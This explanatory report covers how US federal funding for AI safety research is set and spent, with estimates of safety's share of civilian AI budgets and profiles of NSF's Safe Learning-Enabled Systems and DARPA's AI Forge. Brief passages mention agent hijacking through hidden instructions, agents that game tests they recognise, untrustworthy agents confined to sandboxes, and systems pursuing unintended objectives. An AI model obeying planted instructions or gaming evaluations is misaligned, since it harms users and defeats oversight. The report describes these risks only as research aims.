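# Public Funding for AI Safety Research and How It Responds to AI Policy

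## What is public funding for AI safety research, and who decides on it?

Public funding for AI safety research is money that governments spend on studying how AI systems can cause harm and how to prevent it. The money goes to university researchers, government testing centres and companies under contract. In the United States the main agencies are the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university science; the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency; and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which backs high-risk military research. NIST also includes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which began as the US AI Safety Institute.

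Congress provides federal money for AI safety research, the president proposes amounts and can withhold some of the money, and agency staff choose most of the projects. The federal government has no central research fund, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2026). The National Science Foundation typically gets no budget line for a research area such as AI, let alone for AI safety.

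### What counts as safety research

AI safety research is the study of how to prevent AI systems from causing harm through failure, misuse or pursuit of unintended goals, and how to test for these problems. For example, NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme, which opened in 2023 with help from private philanthropy, paid computer scientists to design machine-learning systems that stay safe in conditions their designers did not foresee.

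AI security research is narrower and aims to protect AI systems from attack. Under DARPA's programme Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception, research teams built defences against inputs that an adversary has altered to fool a model, such as an image changed so that a classifier mislabels it.

Trustworthy AI is a broad grant category that covers robustness, interpretability (working out why a model produces the output it does), fairness and privacy. For example, the Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society, at the University of Maryland and partner universities, won $20 million in federal money in 2023. Such an institute does some safety research, along with a good deal of other work.

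An innovation programme is public spending meant to build, spread or apply AI. The pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is one because it gives academics computing time, data and models they could not otherwise afford.

Many projects fit two labels. In January 2025, staff at what is now CAISI published tests of agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page and an AI agent reading it carries them out. The work is security research because it involves an attacker, and safety research because it measures how an agent could come to harm its user. The choice of label greatly affects funding totals, since counting all trustworthy AI research as safety research gives a much larger sum than counting only projects like the NSF programme.

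### Grants, contracts and government laboratories

A US agency can pay outsiders to do research through a grant or a contract, or have its own staff do it. Under a 1977 law, a grant supports work that benefits the public, while a contract buys something for the government's own use. NSF mostly gives grants. Researchers propose projects, other scientists review them, and the winners are free to change direction in response to their results. DARPA relies more on contracts and similar agreements that set milestones, and its managers can drop a team that misses them.

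For in-house work, an agency pays its own staff. At NIST, the money comes from the Scientific and Technical Research and Services account, which, according to the House Science Committee (2026), supports the agency's laboratory programmes and its work on standards. In AI safety, government employees can test an unreleased model under an agreement with its developer and can handle classified information, both of which are hard for a university group. But they also answer to whoever runs the agency that year, while a professor with a signed multi-year grant is somewhat more protected from changes in leadership.

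### From policy document to research project

The NAIRR pilot began with a policy document, an executive order on AI that President Biden signed in October 2023. The order gave NSF 90 days to launch the pilot, and NSF did so in January 2024. The order did not and could not provide money, because under Article I of the Constitution, which the Congressional Research Service quotes in *Continuing Resolutions* (2025), money leaves the Treasury only "in Consequence of Appropriations made by Law". A president can tell federal employees what to work on and agencies how to use money they already have, within the limits Congress has set. Anything beyond that takes an act of Congress. NSF and its partner agencies therefore started the pilot with existing budgets and computing time donated by companies. A later president can also undo an executive order, as President Trump did with this one in January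 2025, though the pilot continued.

Each year the president sends Congress a **budget request**. Agencies draft their own parts, and the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) reviews, revises and approves them, so OMB can remove a programme before Congress sees it. The White House's *National Science Foundation* (2026) contains draft legal text that would give the main NSF research account $3,409,450,000 for fiscal year (FY) 2027. The fiscal year runs from 1 October to 30 September and is named after the year in which it ends. Congress may ignore the entire request. For FY2026 the administration requested $3.9 billion for NSF, a cut of 57%, and $655.2 million for AI research, a slight increase. Congress gave NSF more than twice the total requested.

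An **authorisation** is a law that permits a programme and may specify a sum for it, but doesn't provide the money. The science committees usually write these laws for NSF. Congress can close a programme by repealing its authorisation, but letting the authorised sums expire has little effect. NSF had no authorised total from FY2014 to FY2022, and Congress still funded it every year.

The money comes from an **appropriation**. Congress divides annual spending into 12 bills, one of which covers both NSF and NIST. That bill also funds NASA, the FBI, federal prisons, the Census Bureau and weather forecasting, according to *Overview of FY2026 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Extra funding for AI safety at either agency therefore competes with funding for prisons and space telescopes, and hardly at all with funding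 for weapons programmes in the defence bill, which also funds DARPA. The appropriations committees, either full chamber or a presidential veto can stop the bill. For FY2026, the House committee proposed $7.0 billion for NSF and the Senate committee proposed $9.0 billion. They settled on $8.75 billion, which the president signed into law on 23 January 2026, almost four months into the fiscal year.

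An appropriations act sets sums for whole accounts, and NSF's main research account holds $7.2 billion. Congress gives more detailed instructions in **report language**, the text that accompanies the bill. A Congressional Research Service report, *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026), compares the House and Senate appropriations committees' instructions for FY2026. The Senate committee wanted NSF to spend at least as much on AI research as in FY2024, and $30 million on the NAIRR pilot. The House committee specified $25 million for the pilot and expressed general support for AI research. The Senate committee also supported work on the "transparency, interpretability, and explainability of AI", the instruction closest to safety, but did not specify an amount. Report language is generally not legally binding, as the Supreme Court ruled in *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), but agencies mostly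 follow it because the same committees will write next year's bill.

The agency then draws up a **spending plan** that divides the money among programmes, and it has some room to move funds around. NSF's FY2024 plan had $17.7 million more for research than Congress had appropriated and $17.7 million less for education, which looks like a transfer between the two accounts. OMB must release the money before anyone can commit it, so Mondaq's *FY2027 Federal Funding* warns contractors and local governments that a funding law's enactment does not guarantee immediate access to the money.

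The White House can block funding as well as delay it. In FY2025 Congress labelled $234 million for NSF's large research facilities as emergency spending, which made the money available only if the president agreed with the label. He did not, and NSF lost the money. A more contested method is the "pocket rescission", in which the president asks Congress to cancel funds so late in the fiscal year that they expire before Congress has to answer. The law firm Akin (2026) reports in *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* that the Democrats in line to lead both appropriations committees in January 2027 regard this as illegal and are likely to insist on limits to it.

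Money becomes hard to take back only once it is **obligated**, meaning the agency has signed a grant or contract that commits it to pay. NSF normally has two fiscal years to obligate research money. Until then, the money can be diverted to other uses. When appropriations lapsed in autumn 2025, the administration directed the Defense Department to pay troops from unspent FY2025 money. Press reports said $8 billion of it came from research and testing accounts.

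NSF also needs staff to obligate its funds, and it reportedly lost a third of them between January and July 2025. For FY2026, Congress rejected the president's proposed cut to research but accepted his figure for the account that runs the agency and manages awards, which fell from $448 million to $355 million. NSF therefore has nearly as much money to award as before, but far fewer people to read proposals and sign grants.

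The last decision is which projects to fund. Outside reviewers rate each proposal and NSF staff make the final choice, so scientists have more say than politicians at this stage over exactly what gets studied. An agency can still terminate a grant after signing it. The Congressional Research Service's overview of research funding lists reported terminations and frozen funds among the factors that could disrupt spending in FY2026.

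### What Congress authorised for NSF and what it paid

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 is the clearest example of the gap between authorisation and appropriation. The act is best known for subsidising semiconductor factories, but it also authorised an increase in NSF's budget from $11.9 billion in FY2023 to $18.9 billion in FY2027. Its initial list of key technologies includes AI. The Congressional Research Service provides the figures to FY2025, along with the authorised sums and the request for FY2026. Its later overview gives the final FY2026 appropriation, and *FY2027 Budget and Appropriations Table* (2026), from the Council of Graduate Schools (CGS), gives the FY2027 request.

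| Fiscal year | Authorised ($bn) | President's request ($bn) | Appropriated ($bn) | Appropriated as share of authorised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 11.9 | 10.5 | 8.8 | 74% |
| 2024 | 15.6 | 11.3 | 9.1 | 58% |
| 2025 | 16.7 | 10.2 | 9.1 | 54% |
| 2026 | 17.8 | 3.9 | 8.75 | 49% |
| 2027 | 18.9 | 4.0 | undecided in early December 2026 | – |

The FY2023 figure leaves out a one-off supplement of about $1.0 billion, and the FY2025 figure includes $234 million that NSF never received. Over the first four years, Congress authorised about $62 billion and appropriated about $37 billion, including the supplement. The shortfall grew every year because the authorised sum rose by half while the regular appropriation stayed flat. Neither president requested the full amount. President Biden's requests for FY2024 and FY2025, both made after the act became law, fell short by more than $4 billion and more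 than $6 billion respectively.

Earlier NSF budgets also fell short of what Congress had authorised. In 2002 Congress authorised growth to $9.8 billion by FY2007, but it appropriated $5.9 billion for that year. Laws passed in 2007 and 2010 authorised growth to $8.3 billion by FY2013, when NSF received $6.9 billion. In 2023 dollars, NSF's FY2025 appropriation was only $195 million higher than its FY2003 appropriation.

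The most likely explanation is that members who vote to authorise a large sum get credit for supporting science without taking money from other programmes, while appropriators have to fit NSF into the same bill as the FBI. A headline that Congress has "authorised" some amount for AI safety is therefore weak evidence that researchers will receive the money.

For researchers, the shortfall means rejected proposals. NSF's director told Congress in 2021 that the agency was funding only half of the proposals that reviewers thought worth supporting. NSF estimated that the FY2026 budget request would have reduced the success rate for competitive awards from 26% to 7%.

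### What a continuing resolution does to new programmes

When Congress has not finished its spending bills by 1 October, it usually passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps spending near the previous year's level. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress has needed at least one in all but three of the 49 fiscal years since FY1977, and the last year without one was FY1997.

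The continuing resolution in force in early December 2026 became law in early September and runs to 11 December, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. It holds most programmes at FY2026 rates. An agency gets roughly its annual sum multiplied by the fraction of the year covered, so NSF, with $8.75 billion a year, gets about $1.7 billion for 72 days.

For a new programme, the restrictions matter more than the funding rate. Section 104 of the *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027* (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026) bars agencies from using the money to start any project that had no funding in FY2026. Section 109 stops programmes that normally pay out most of their money early in the year from doing so, and from awarding grants that would limit Congress's later funding decisions. Section 110 requires agencies to take only "the most limited funding action"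 that keeps existing work going. The Defense Department's ban on new projects is stricter and applies to individual subprogrammes, so a new DARPA effort with its own budget entry would have to wait.

How much this affects a safety programme depends on its form. NSF already funds AI research from a large general account, so a new call for safety proposals within that account probably does not count as a new start, but a new institute or testing centre with its own budget line would. Agencies can sometimes begin new work with money left over from earlier years, and Congress can add exceptions, known as anomalies. Even established programmes tend to slow down, because managers who do not know their final budget delay hiring and awards.

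The delays can add up. Congress never passed regular FY2025 appropriations bills. It extended FY2024 levels for the whole year, then used them again as the baseline for the stopgap that followed the autumn 2025 funding lapse. As a result, NSF worked until January 2026 from sums that Congress had settled in March 2024. Its budget for studying AI systems could barely change in those nearly two years, even though the systems changed a great deal.

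The same may happen with FY2027. Senator Mike Rounds, a member of the Appropriations Committee, told reporters in November that he was "not hearing anybody talking about actually getting the appropriation bills done" (Trapnell, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, 2026). OMB has asked Congress for an extension to 31 March 2027. The exceptions that Akin describes in *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) include money for NASA's Artemis moon programme, the Golden Dome missile shield and submarines.

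## How much of the federal AI research budget goes to safety?

No US agency publishes a total for AI safety research. Civilian agencies had about $3.3 billion for AI research in FY2025, and public documents suggest that roughly 0.3% to 6% of it went to safety, depending mostly on what counts as safety. The low figure covers only CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, while the high figure covers all of NIST's AI research and every NSF grant on trustworthy AI.

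### Why there is no official figure

The fullest record of federal AI research comes from the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development programme (NITRD), through which the White House coordinates computing research across agencies. A 2019 executive order from President Trump required agencies to account for AI research in a standard way, and NITRD has published figures every year since the FY2020 budget request.

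The figures are broken down by agency and technology. NITRD's *Supplement to the President's FY 2026 Budget Request* (2026) divides computing research into 12 subject areas, including AI, robotics, electronics and cybersecurity. Safety research is defined by its purpose, so it falls under several of these areas. For example, a project to stop a warehouse robot from hitting people belongs under robotics, while one on attacks that exploit flaws in an AI system's goals belongs under AI.

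The supplement describes some safety work under "security and resilience of AI systems", including research on interpretability, controllability and steerability (how well people can direct a system), and defences against tampering and data leaks. But it gives no funding figure for this area or the other five areas of AI research it covers.

NITRD's *2020–2024 Progress Report* (2024) came closer to sorting the work by purpose. It grouped federal AI research under nine strategies, one of which was to ensure the safety and security of AI systems. A table marks the agencies that made "some level of effort" on each strategy, including 11 of the 21 agencies for safety and security. An agency with a single small project gets the same mark as one with a large programme, so the table doesn't help estimate spending.

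The government could produce a safety figure if Congress asked for one. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 required agencies to report their spending on the National AI Research Institutes, a network of university centres, and NITRD now publishes that spending in a separate table. NITRD also publishes each agency's spending on advanced wireless research, a subcategory of its networking figures. A safety figure would be harder to produce, because agencies would first have to agree on a definition and then divide the spending on projects that have several aims.

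### What the agencies report

Agencies sort their own programmes into NITRD's categories and report AI research in two parts. "Core AI" is research mainly about AI, such as general methods for machine learning. "Crosscut" is the AI portion of programmes mainly about something else, such as robotics or data management. For FY2025, agencies estimated $2.36 billion of core AI and $1.83 billion of crosscut, or $4.19 billion in total.

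| Agency, FY2025 estimate | Core AI ($m) | Crosscut ($m) | Total ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | 289.2 | 975.7 | 1,264.9 |
| NSF | 549.4 | 340.7 | 890.1 |
| Defense Department, including DARPA | 753.8 | 100.7 | 854.5 |
| Energy Department | 481.0 | 164.7 | 645.7 |
| NIST | 47.1 | 8.4 | 55.5 |
| All others | 236.9 | 243.7 | 480.6 |
| Total | 2,357.4 | 1,833.9 | 4,191.3 |

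Excluding the Defense Department, the total is $3.34 billion. More than a third of that goes to NIH, which funds medical research, and over three quarters of NIH's share is crosscut. Much of the "AI research budget" therefore pays for biomedical data and computing, and a low percentage for safety partly reflects the inclusion of money that was never meant for studying AI systems.

*Innovation Lightbulb*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, puts federal investment in non-defence AI research at roughly $3.3 billion in FY2025. NITRD's online dashboard has almost the same number for that year, $3,316.1 million, but that was President Biden's request, which NITRD (2024) published in November 2024. The $3.3 billion figure is still about right, though partly by luck, because the newer estimate, which reflects the money Congress actually provided,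 is $3.34 billion.

The label "non-defence" is also loose. NITRD applies it to its dashboard, but the agencies listed there include the Missile Defense Agency and the Space Force. The $3.34 billion total includes $85.5 million at the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that maintains nuclear weapons. Without it, the total would be $3.25 billion. Neither correction changes the safety percentages much.

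Both totals are far below the best-known target for AI research. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an expert body that Congress had set up, recommended doubling non-defence funding every year, to reach $16 billion in FY2025 and $32 billion in FY2026. Funding in FY2025 was about a fifth of that year's target. For FY2026 the president requested about $2.2 billion outside defence. Congress rejected some of the largest proposed cuts, including most of those at NSF, so the final figure is probably higher.

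The $32 billion target is a poor benchmark for safety research because it covers all AI research, so the government could meet it without spending more on safety. The commission was aiming for technological leadership over rivals. According to the Special Competitive Studies Project, founded by the commission's former chair Eric Schmidt, the target mirrors federal spending on biomedical research (SCSP, 2024).

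The agencies' own figures contain several kinds of error, one of which comes from estimating by formula. NIH counts 40.3% of its research on large-scale data as AI research in its FY2024 figures, FY2025 estimate and FY2026 request. For computing infrastructure, the share is 24.3% in all three years. A new count of projects each year would be unlikely to give identical shares, so NIH probably applied fixed percentages. The large-scale data item alone is worth $533.1 million, about a sixth of all civilian AI research in FY2025.

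Definitions of AI research also vary between documents. In NITRD's tables, the FY2026 request for AI research at NSF is $516.7 million, down 42% from the year before, but elsewhere the administration described a slight increase to $655.2 million.

Agencies also leave some AI spending out of their reports. DARPA reports $323.9 million of core AI for FY2025 but no crosscut. It also reports $730.8 million for electronics and $261.9 million for cybersecurity, and some of that work probably involves AI. *One Bad NOFO?* (2025), a review of the notices in which agencies invite grant applications, also found AI funding that the aggregated reports miss.

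The figures are also published late. The FY2026 supplement came out in May 2026, a year after the request it describes and four months after Congress had settled NSF's actual budget. SCSP criticises the lack of standardised and timely reporting, and adds that continuing resolutions make it harder to see where money goes within an agency. Labels can also change between years. By October 2026 the NITRD website had renamed its AI research group and dashboard "Super Intelligence R&D", and it now describes the group as having coordinated "SI R&D" since 2018. Comparisons across years will need to check whether the contents changed along with the name.

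### Sorting NSF grants by hand

Grant descriptions are a better guide to safety work than agency totals because they show what researchers plan to do. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, published the most useful count in *Trust Issues*. *Trust Issues* examines how much of NSF's AI funding supported trustworthy AI from FY2018 to FY2022, but it covers only the computer science directorate, the agency's main funder of AI research.

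The researchers searched NSF's public database for terms such as "machine learning", "computer vision" and "reinforcement learning". They kept the search broad to miss as few AI grants as possible, and it returned about 1,000 grants a year, many of them not really about AI. They then drew 100 at random from each year, 500 in all, and read the title and abstract of each one.

The researchers gave every grant a main category and, where it had several aims, a second or third. Four categories made up trustworthy AI: robustness and safety, interpretability, fairness, and privacy. Two others covered making AI more capable and applying it to another field, such as climate science. The researchers removed grants that were not about AI and calculated each main category's share of the remaining money.

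Robustness and safety received about 6% of AI funding, more than any other trustworthy AI category over the full period. Interpretability and fairness received about 2% each. Privacy grew from almost nothing in 2018 to the largest of the four categories in 2022. The study's summary reports an increase from 0.1% to about 5%, while its findings report one from under 1% to over 6%. Together the four categories made up 10% to 15% of AI funding in a typical year. Including grants with trustworthy AI as a secondary aim raised the five-year figure to about 18%.

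The total showed no clear trend, although the national AI research plans of 2016 and 2019 both made trustworthiness a crucial objective. NSF set up programmes dedicated to it, but the Federation of American Scientists estimated that these received only around $20 million a year, out of nearly $800 million that NSF spent on AI research. Most of the funding that the study counted as trustworthy AI therefore came through general grant competitions, and a search for programmes with "safe" or "trustworthy" in the title would have missed it.

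The sample is small for the precision of some of these numbers. If six of 100 sampled grants fall in a category, sampling error alone means the true share could be anywhere from about 3% to 12%. The real uncertainty is greater because the researchers excluded non-AI grants, which shrank the sample, and measured money rather than numbers of grants, so a single large award could move a category by several points. The five-year averages are more reliable than the changes between years. The rise in privacy funding may be real, but it depends on a handful of grants.

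The sorting also depends on judgement. Abstracts are short, researchers write them partly to impress reviewers, and an abstract can mention robustness even if the project does little work on it. An important safety aim may appear only in the full proposal, which NSF does not publish. The study calls its estimates "neither exact nor conclusive".

The study's categories are too broad for AI safety in particular. One of its examples of robustness research is a project to help a vision model learn dependable patterns instead of accidental ones. That is safety research in the sense of preventing failures, but it is very different from testing whether a chatbot will help someone build a weapon. Privacy research mostly protects the people whose data a model learns from, and most of it is not AI safety research.

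The last grants in the sample date from before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and nobody appears to have published a comparable count since. According to *Whose Safety?* (2026), which classifies AI research papers by topic, work on understanding models fell from 56% of safety papers in 2020 to 33% in 2025. Robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling together rose from 18% to 60%, as researchers turned to attacking and constraining language models. These figures cover papers rather than grants, and some of the yearly samples are small. Even so, a new count of NSF grants would need to add categories for red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and safeguards.

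NSF's grants may not be representative of other agencies' grants either. According to NSF's *AI Impacts*, the agency provides roughly 25% of federal support for AI research at US colleges and universities. The rest comes from agencies with quite different aims, and nobody has sorted their grants in the same way.

### Searching for AI projects by keyword

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has tried a method that can handle far more projects. *Measuring the AI content of government‑funded R&D projects* uses software to search project descriptions for a list of key AI terms, covering 13 funding databases from eight countries and the European Union. It then uses the matches to estimate how many AI projects each funder supports and how much money these receive. The same rules apply to every database, so one person's judgement about a particular grant matters less, and others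 can repeat the search later.

Keyword searches have their own problems. A project that uses machine learning to study rainfall contains the same words as one that studies machine learning, which is why the NSF search returned so many irrelevant grants. A list of terms also goes out of date as researchers adopt new ones. Both problems would be worse in a search for safety research. "Alignment" means something else in genetics, "robust" appears in abstracts on almost any subject, and a road-safety project that uses AI would match both "AI" and "safety". The OECD's method, which its researchers presented as a proof of concept, measures AI content. To measure safety research, somebody would have to build a second list of terms and check the results by hand.

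*Spurring Science*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), uses a database of 235,692 grants from 45 US agencies. It warns that agencies vary greatly in what they report about their grants, which limits any analysis however the data are collected. A grant database also leaves out research by the government's own employees, such as the model testing at CAISI.

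The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), finds about $20.4 billion in US AI-related contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024, an average of $1.7 billion a year. NITRD's figure for FY2024 alone is $3.9 billion, including defence. The two totals can't be used to check each other, because contracts include purchases of AI products and NITRD's figures include in-house research.

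### A narrow and a broad estimate

A rough estimate has to combine these sources. The table below uses the $3.34 billion of civilian AI research in FY2025 as the total throughout and applies the old NSF percentages to NSF's $890.1 million for that year.

| What counts as safety research | Amount ($m) | Share of civilian AI research |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI only | 10 | 0.3% |
| CAISI and NSF's awards for safe AI systems | up to 21 | up to 0.6% |
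| All AI research at NIST, including CAISI | 55.5 | 1.7% |
| CAISI and NSF grants on robustness and interpretability (8% of NSF's AI research) | 81 | 2.4% |
| All AI research at NIST and NSF grants on trustworthy AI (15% of NSF's AI research) | 189 | 5.7% |

The narrow definition counts only work that the government funds explicitly as AI safety. CAISI has about $10 million a year. NSF announced $10.9 million in awards under its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme, but these cover several years and include philanthropic money, so the federal contribution to them in any one year was well below that total.

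The broad definition includes all research that might help with safety. It counts NSF grants on fairness and privacy and all of NIST's AI research, although some of NIST's work is on measurement and standards that have little connection to safety. The estimate also assumes that NSF still spends 15% of its AI money on trustworthy AI, the upper end of what the federation found.

The NSF shares come from one directorate in FY2018 to FY2022, while the $890.1 million covers all of NSF in FY2025, including crosscut research that may have less to do with safety. Applying the shares only to NSF's core AI funding would reduce the estimate for robustness and interpretability from $81 million to $54 million, and the broad estimate from $189 million to $138 million.

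Even defensible figures can mislead, because safety spending can usually be made to look large or small by choosing a different denominator. About 15% of NSF's AI grants go to trustworthy AI. CAISI's $10 million is 0.3% of all civilian federal AI research funding, but 18% of NIST's.

Even the broad estimate leaves out NIH, the Energy Department and every other civilian agency. Some of them do relevant work. For example, NITRD's progress report lists both the Energy Department's science office and its nuclear security agency under safety and security. If every civilian agency spent 15% of its AI money on trustworthy AI, the total would be about $500 million. That is very unlikely, because the 15% figure comes from computer science grants, and much of the other agencies' money pays for applying AI to medicine, energy or farming.

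The most defensible single estimate is probably that about 2% of civilian AI research funding goes to safety. This counts CAISI and NSF's work on robustness and interpretability, two subjects that, unlike privacy, fall largely within AI safety research. The estimate could easily be too high or too low by a factor of two or three. Research on the risks of the most capable current systems is probably a small part of it, because the NSF shares predate most of those systems.

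### What defence spending leaves unknown

All of these estimates exclude the Defense Department, which reported $854.5 million of AI research for FY2025. Part of that goes to making AI systems reliable and hard to deceive, but the department, like the civilian agencies, does not break down its spending by purpose. If 8% went to robustness and interpretability, as at NSF, that would add about $68 million and nearly double the middle estimate. Little evidence supports or contradicts that assumption, and armed forces have equally strong reasons to spend the money on making weapons work as intended and on making them more capable.

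NITRD publishes only unclassified figures, so its budget tables leave out classified research. The National Security Agency and IARPA, which funds research for the intelligence agencies, both take part in the programme, but neither has a line in the tables. They may be funding work on how AI models deceive users or leak secrets, but outsiders would not know how much they spend on it.

Contract records show a little more about the scale of defence AI, but not about research. Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026), in *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, describe contract spending as rising sharply and concentrated in the Defense Department. IBM's *Federal AI Spending in 2026* counts 1,319 Defense Department contracts out of 1,743, with a potential value of $90.7 billion, or 98.9% of the total. Potential value is the most the government could pay if it used every option in a contract,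 and it covers ordinary purchases as well as research, so it cannot be added to NITRD's figures or used as a research budget.

Including secret programmes would raise both safety spending and total spending on AI research, so the share for safety could be higher or lower than in the civilian figures.

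## Which federal programmes pay outside researchers to work on safety?

Two federal programmes stand out for paying, or planning to pay, outside researchers to work specifically on AI safety. NSF opened Safe Learning-Enabled Systems in 2023 and has since closed it. DARPA and NSF launched AI Forge in June 2026, but no award to a university was publicly known by November. DARPA also runs narrower programmes on reliable and secure AI for the military. Most federal safety research at universities probably still depends on NSF's general grant competitions, and nearly $1 billion of NSF grants had stalled by July 2026.

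### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

NSF published its call for proposals, including the planned budget and both application deadlines, on 27 February 2023. President Biden's executive order on AI came eight months later, so it can't explain the programme.

Part of the programme's money was private. Open Philanthropy, a US grant-maker that focuses partly on risks from advanced AI, recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for it. NSF planned to award $20 million over two years, according to its *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023). If that figure includes the donation, NSF's own share was about $15 million, or $7.5 million a year. That annual amount is less than 1% of what NSF reported for AI research in FY2025. NSF barred employees of Open Philanthropy and its partner foundation, Good Ventures, from taking part in any proposal, even unpaid. The donors could still influence the choice of subject,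 since NSF built the programme around goals it shared with them.

Developers usually test a machine-learning model on a fixed set of examples. A good score is little evidence of how the model will behave in conditions the examples leave out, so NSF asked for stronger evidence. Each team had to explain in plain English what safety meant for its system, state the conditions under which the system would stay safe, and offer a way to check how safe it stayed. The team then had to test its method in rigorous simulations, on prototypes and on real systems, which could be small-scale versions. For a warehouse robot, a team might claim that it always stops half a metre short of a person as long as its cameras work and the floor is dry, and then look for situations where the claim fails.

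NSF was interested in crashes and also in silent failures, such as a model reporting high confidence about data unlike anything in its training. Its list of undesirable behaviour also includes "competently achieving unintended objectives", which is the central worry of alignment research.

The NSF programme excluded projects that would improve safety only as a by-product of better scores on standard tasks. Without this restriction, almost any improvement to a model could pass as safety work, since a more accurate model makes fewer mistakes. NSF also excluded research on protecting systems from adversaries, so the programme did not cover AI security research.

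Smaller projects could receive up to $800,000 over three years. Larger ones could receive up to $1.5 million over four years, but had to include experiments on a real system. NSF expected to make about nine awards a year.

NSF announced $10.9 million for 11 projects, about $1 million each. The total is close to the $10 million planned for a single year, so these projects were probably chosen from the proposals submitted for the May 2023 deadline.

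One of them, at the University of Virginia, aims to find rare but realistic situations in which self-driving software fails, then improve the software so that the same failures don't happen again. At Princeton, researchers planned a supervisory system that continuously monitors a robot and intervenes when the robot is about to do something unsafe. A Harvard team proposed checks and fail-safes for generative AI such as ChatGPT, backed by mathematical assurances that a system will behave as intended.

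Only the Harvard project and one at UCLA and the University of Illinois are clearly about generative AI. Most of the others concern robots, vehicles, power grids or reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Their methods may be hard to transfer to chatbots, because nobody has defined a harmful answer as precisely as engineers can define a collision.

NSF's announcement describes what the teams planned to do, so it doesn't show whether they succeeded. The projects could last three or four years, so some were probably still running in late 2026.

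Researchers had until 16 January 2024 to apply for the second year of awards from NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* programme. Its web page gives no total for that round and marks the programme as archived. The original call covered only FY2023 and FY2024, so NSF may not have cut the programme short. But a programme without its own budget line ends without a vote in Congress unless agency staff decide to renew it.

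### AI Forge

DARPA's AI Forge programme began as a recommendation in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. In January 2026, DARPA held a workshop with eight leading AI companies and chief AI officers from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. The workshop's main product was DARPA's report *AI Forge* (2026), which sets out 15 research challenges in interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness. DARPA announced the programme on 1 June 2026 and asked universities to describe what they could contribute. By DARPA's count, nearly 130 responded.

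DARPA wants interpretability methods that identify which mechanisms inside a model caused a decision, so that an operator can predict how the model will behave under stress. Many interpretability methods show only that some feature mattered to the decision. DARPA also wants ways to trace failures that build up over a long series of actions, including when investigators can't see inside the model.

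DARPA defines AI control as techniques for building systems that "reliably execute human intent". Safety researchers often use the term more narrowly, for measures that limit the damage a model can do even if it is working against its users. AI Forge covers both meanings. DARPA wants models that stop and ask for guidance when they are unsure and the stakes are high. It also wants secure sandboxes (restricted computing environments) designed on the assumption that the agent inside may not be trustworthy. Another challenge is to develop tests that predict how agents will behave in real use, because a capable agent can game tests once it learns to recognise them.

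NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme left out adversarial robustness, which NSF describes as AI's ability to keep working as intended under deliberate attack.

DARPA argues that public money is needed because companies neglect problems whose solutions bring no immediate commercial payoff. This argument is more convincing for some challenges than for others. Few civilian customers need an agent that can work across several levels of classified information without leaking any of it. But AI companies have commercial reasons to find out why their own agents fail, and the largest already do such research. DARPA says it will complement their work rather than duplicate it. The companies help choose the challenges, which should reduce duplication but also gives them some influence over what public money funds.

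Riverside Research, a non-profit, administers the competitions, and the software company GovSignals runs the website. According to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, Riverside passes university proposals to a governing council, which invites some teams to a pitch day and picks the winners. Riverside negotiates a subcontract with each winning university. At the end, the teams demonstrate their results to the council. The arrangement is much more like a DARPA contract than an ordinary NSF grant.

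| | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | AI Forge, first competition |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum award | $1.5 million | $1.5 million, with computing on top |
| Length | up to four years | 12 months |
| Written proposal | up to 15 pages | up to five pages, followed by a pitch |
| Who could lead a project | US universities and some non-profit research organisations | US universities and military academies |
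| Entries per institution | no limit | one |
| Who chose the winners | NSF staff, after outside review | governing council |
| Research on attacks | excluded | one of three areas |

The maximum award is the same, but an AI Forge team would have to spend it in a year. Short projects suit a fast-moving field, and DARPA plans to revise the challenges every six months. A year is too short to train a doctoral student, though, and universities may struggle to recruit good researchers for jobs that could end after 12 months.

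The limit of one entry per university spreads the opportunities widely, but Berkeley or MIT, with many researchers working on these subjects, can enter no more proposals than a university with only one such researcher. Project leaders must be US citizens or permanent residents, and foreign members of a team need approval before the pitch stage. Independent non-profit AI safety groups can't lead a project, but a university can bring in outside partners if Riverside approves.

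DARPA originally advertised larger awards. Its programme manager, Matthew Marge, described projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more in a letter that appears in *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*. DARPA gave the same range in its formal request to universities and said it expected to make several awards. The first competition then had a cap of $1.5 million, including staff costs and overheads.

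Applicants estimate separately how much computing and model access they need, with no fixed limit per project. For many university groups, this support could be worth as much as the cash. In the first competition, teams would use models through the cloud rather than on their own machines. Ordinary cloud services do not show what happens inside a model, so interpretability researchers may need either special access from the companies or models with public weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves).

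It is unclear whether any university has received money. The first competition had closed by late August, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge*, and the website then listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects. By November, GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* listed nine challenges for a second competition but no winners from the first. The new challenges include controlling AI systems that do research on their own. The list also adds a fourth area, AI assurance, which covers evidence that a system can still be trusted with a particular mission as conditions change.

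DARPA may have picked winners without announcing them, or Riverside may still be negotiating subcontracts. Sixteen months after the Action Plan, the recommendation had led to a detailed research agenda and a competition, but not yet to any publicly visible research projects.

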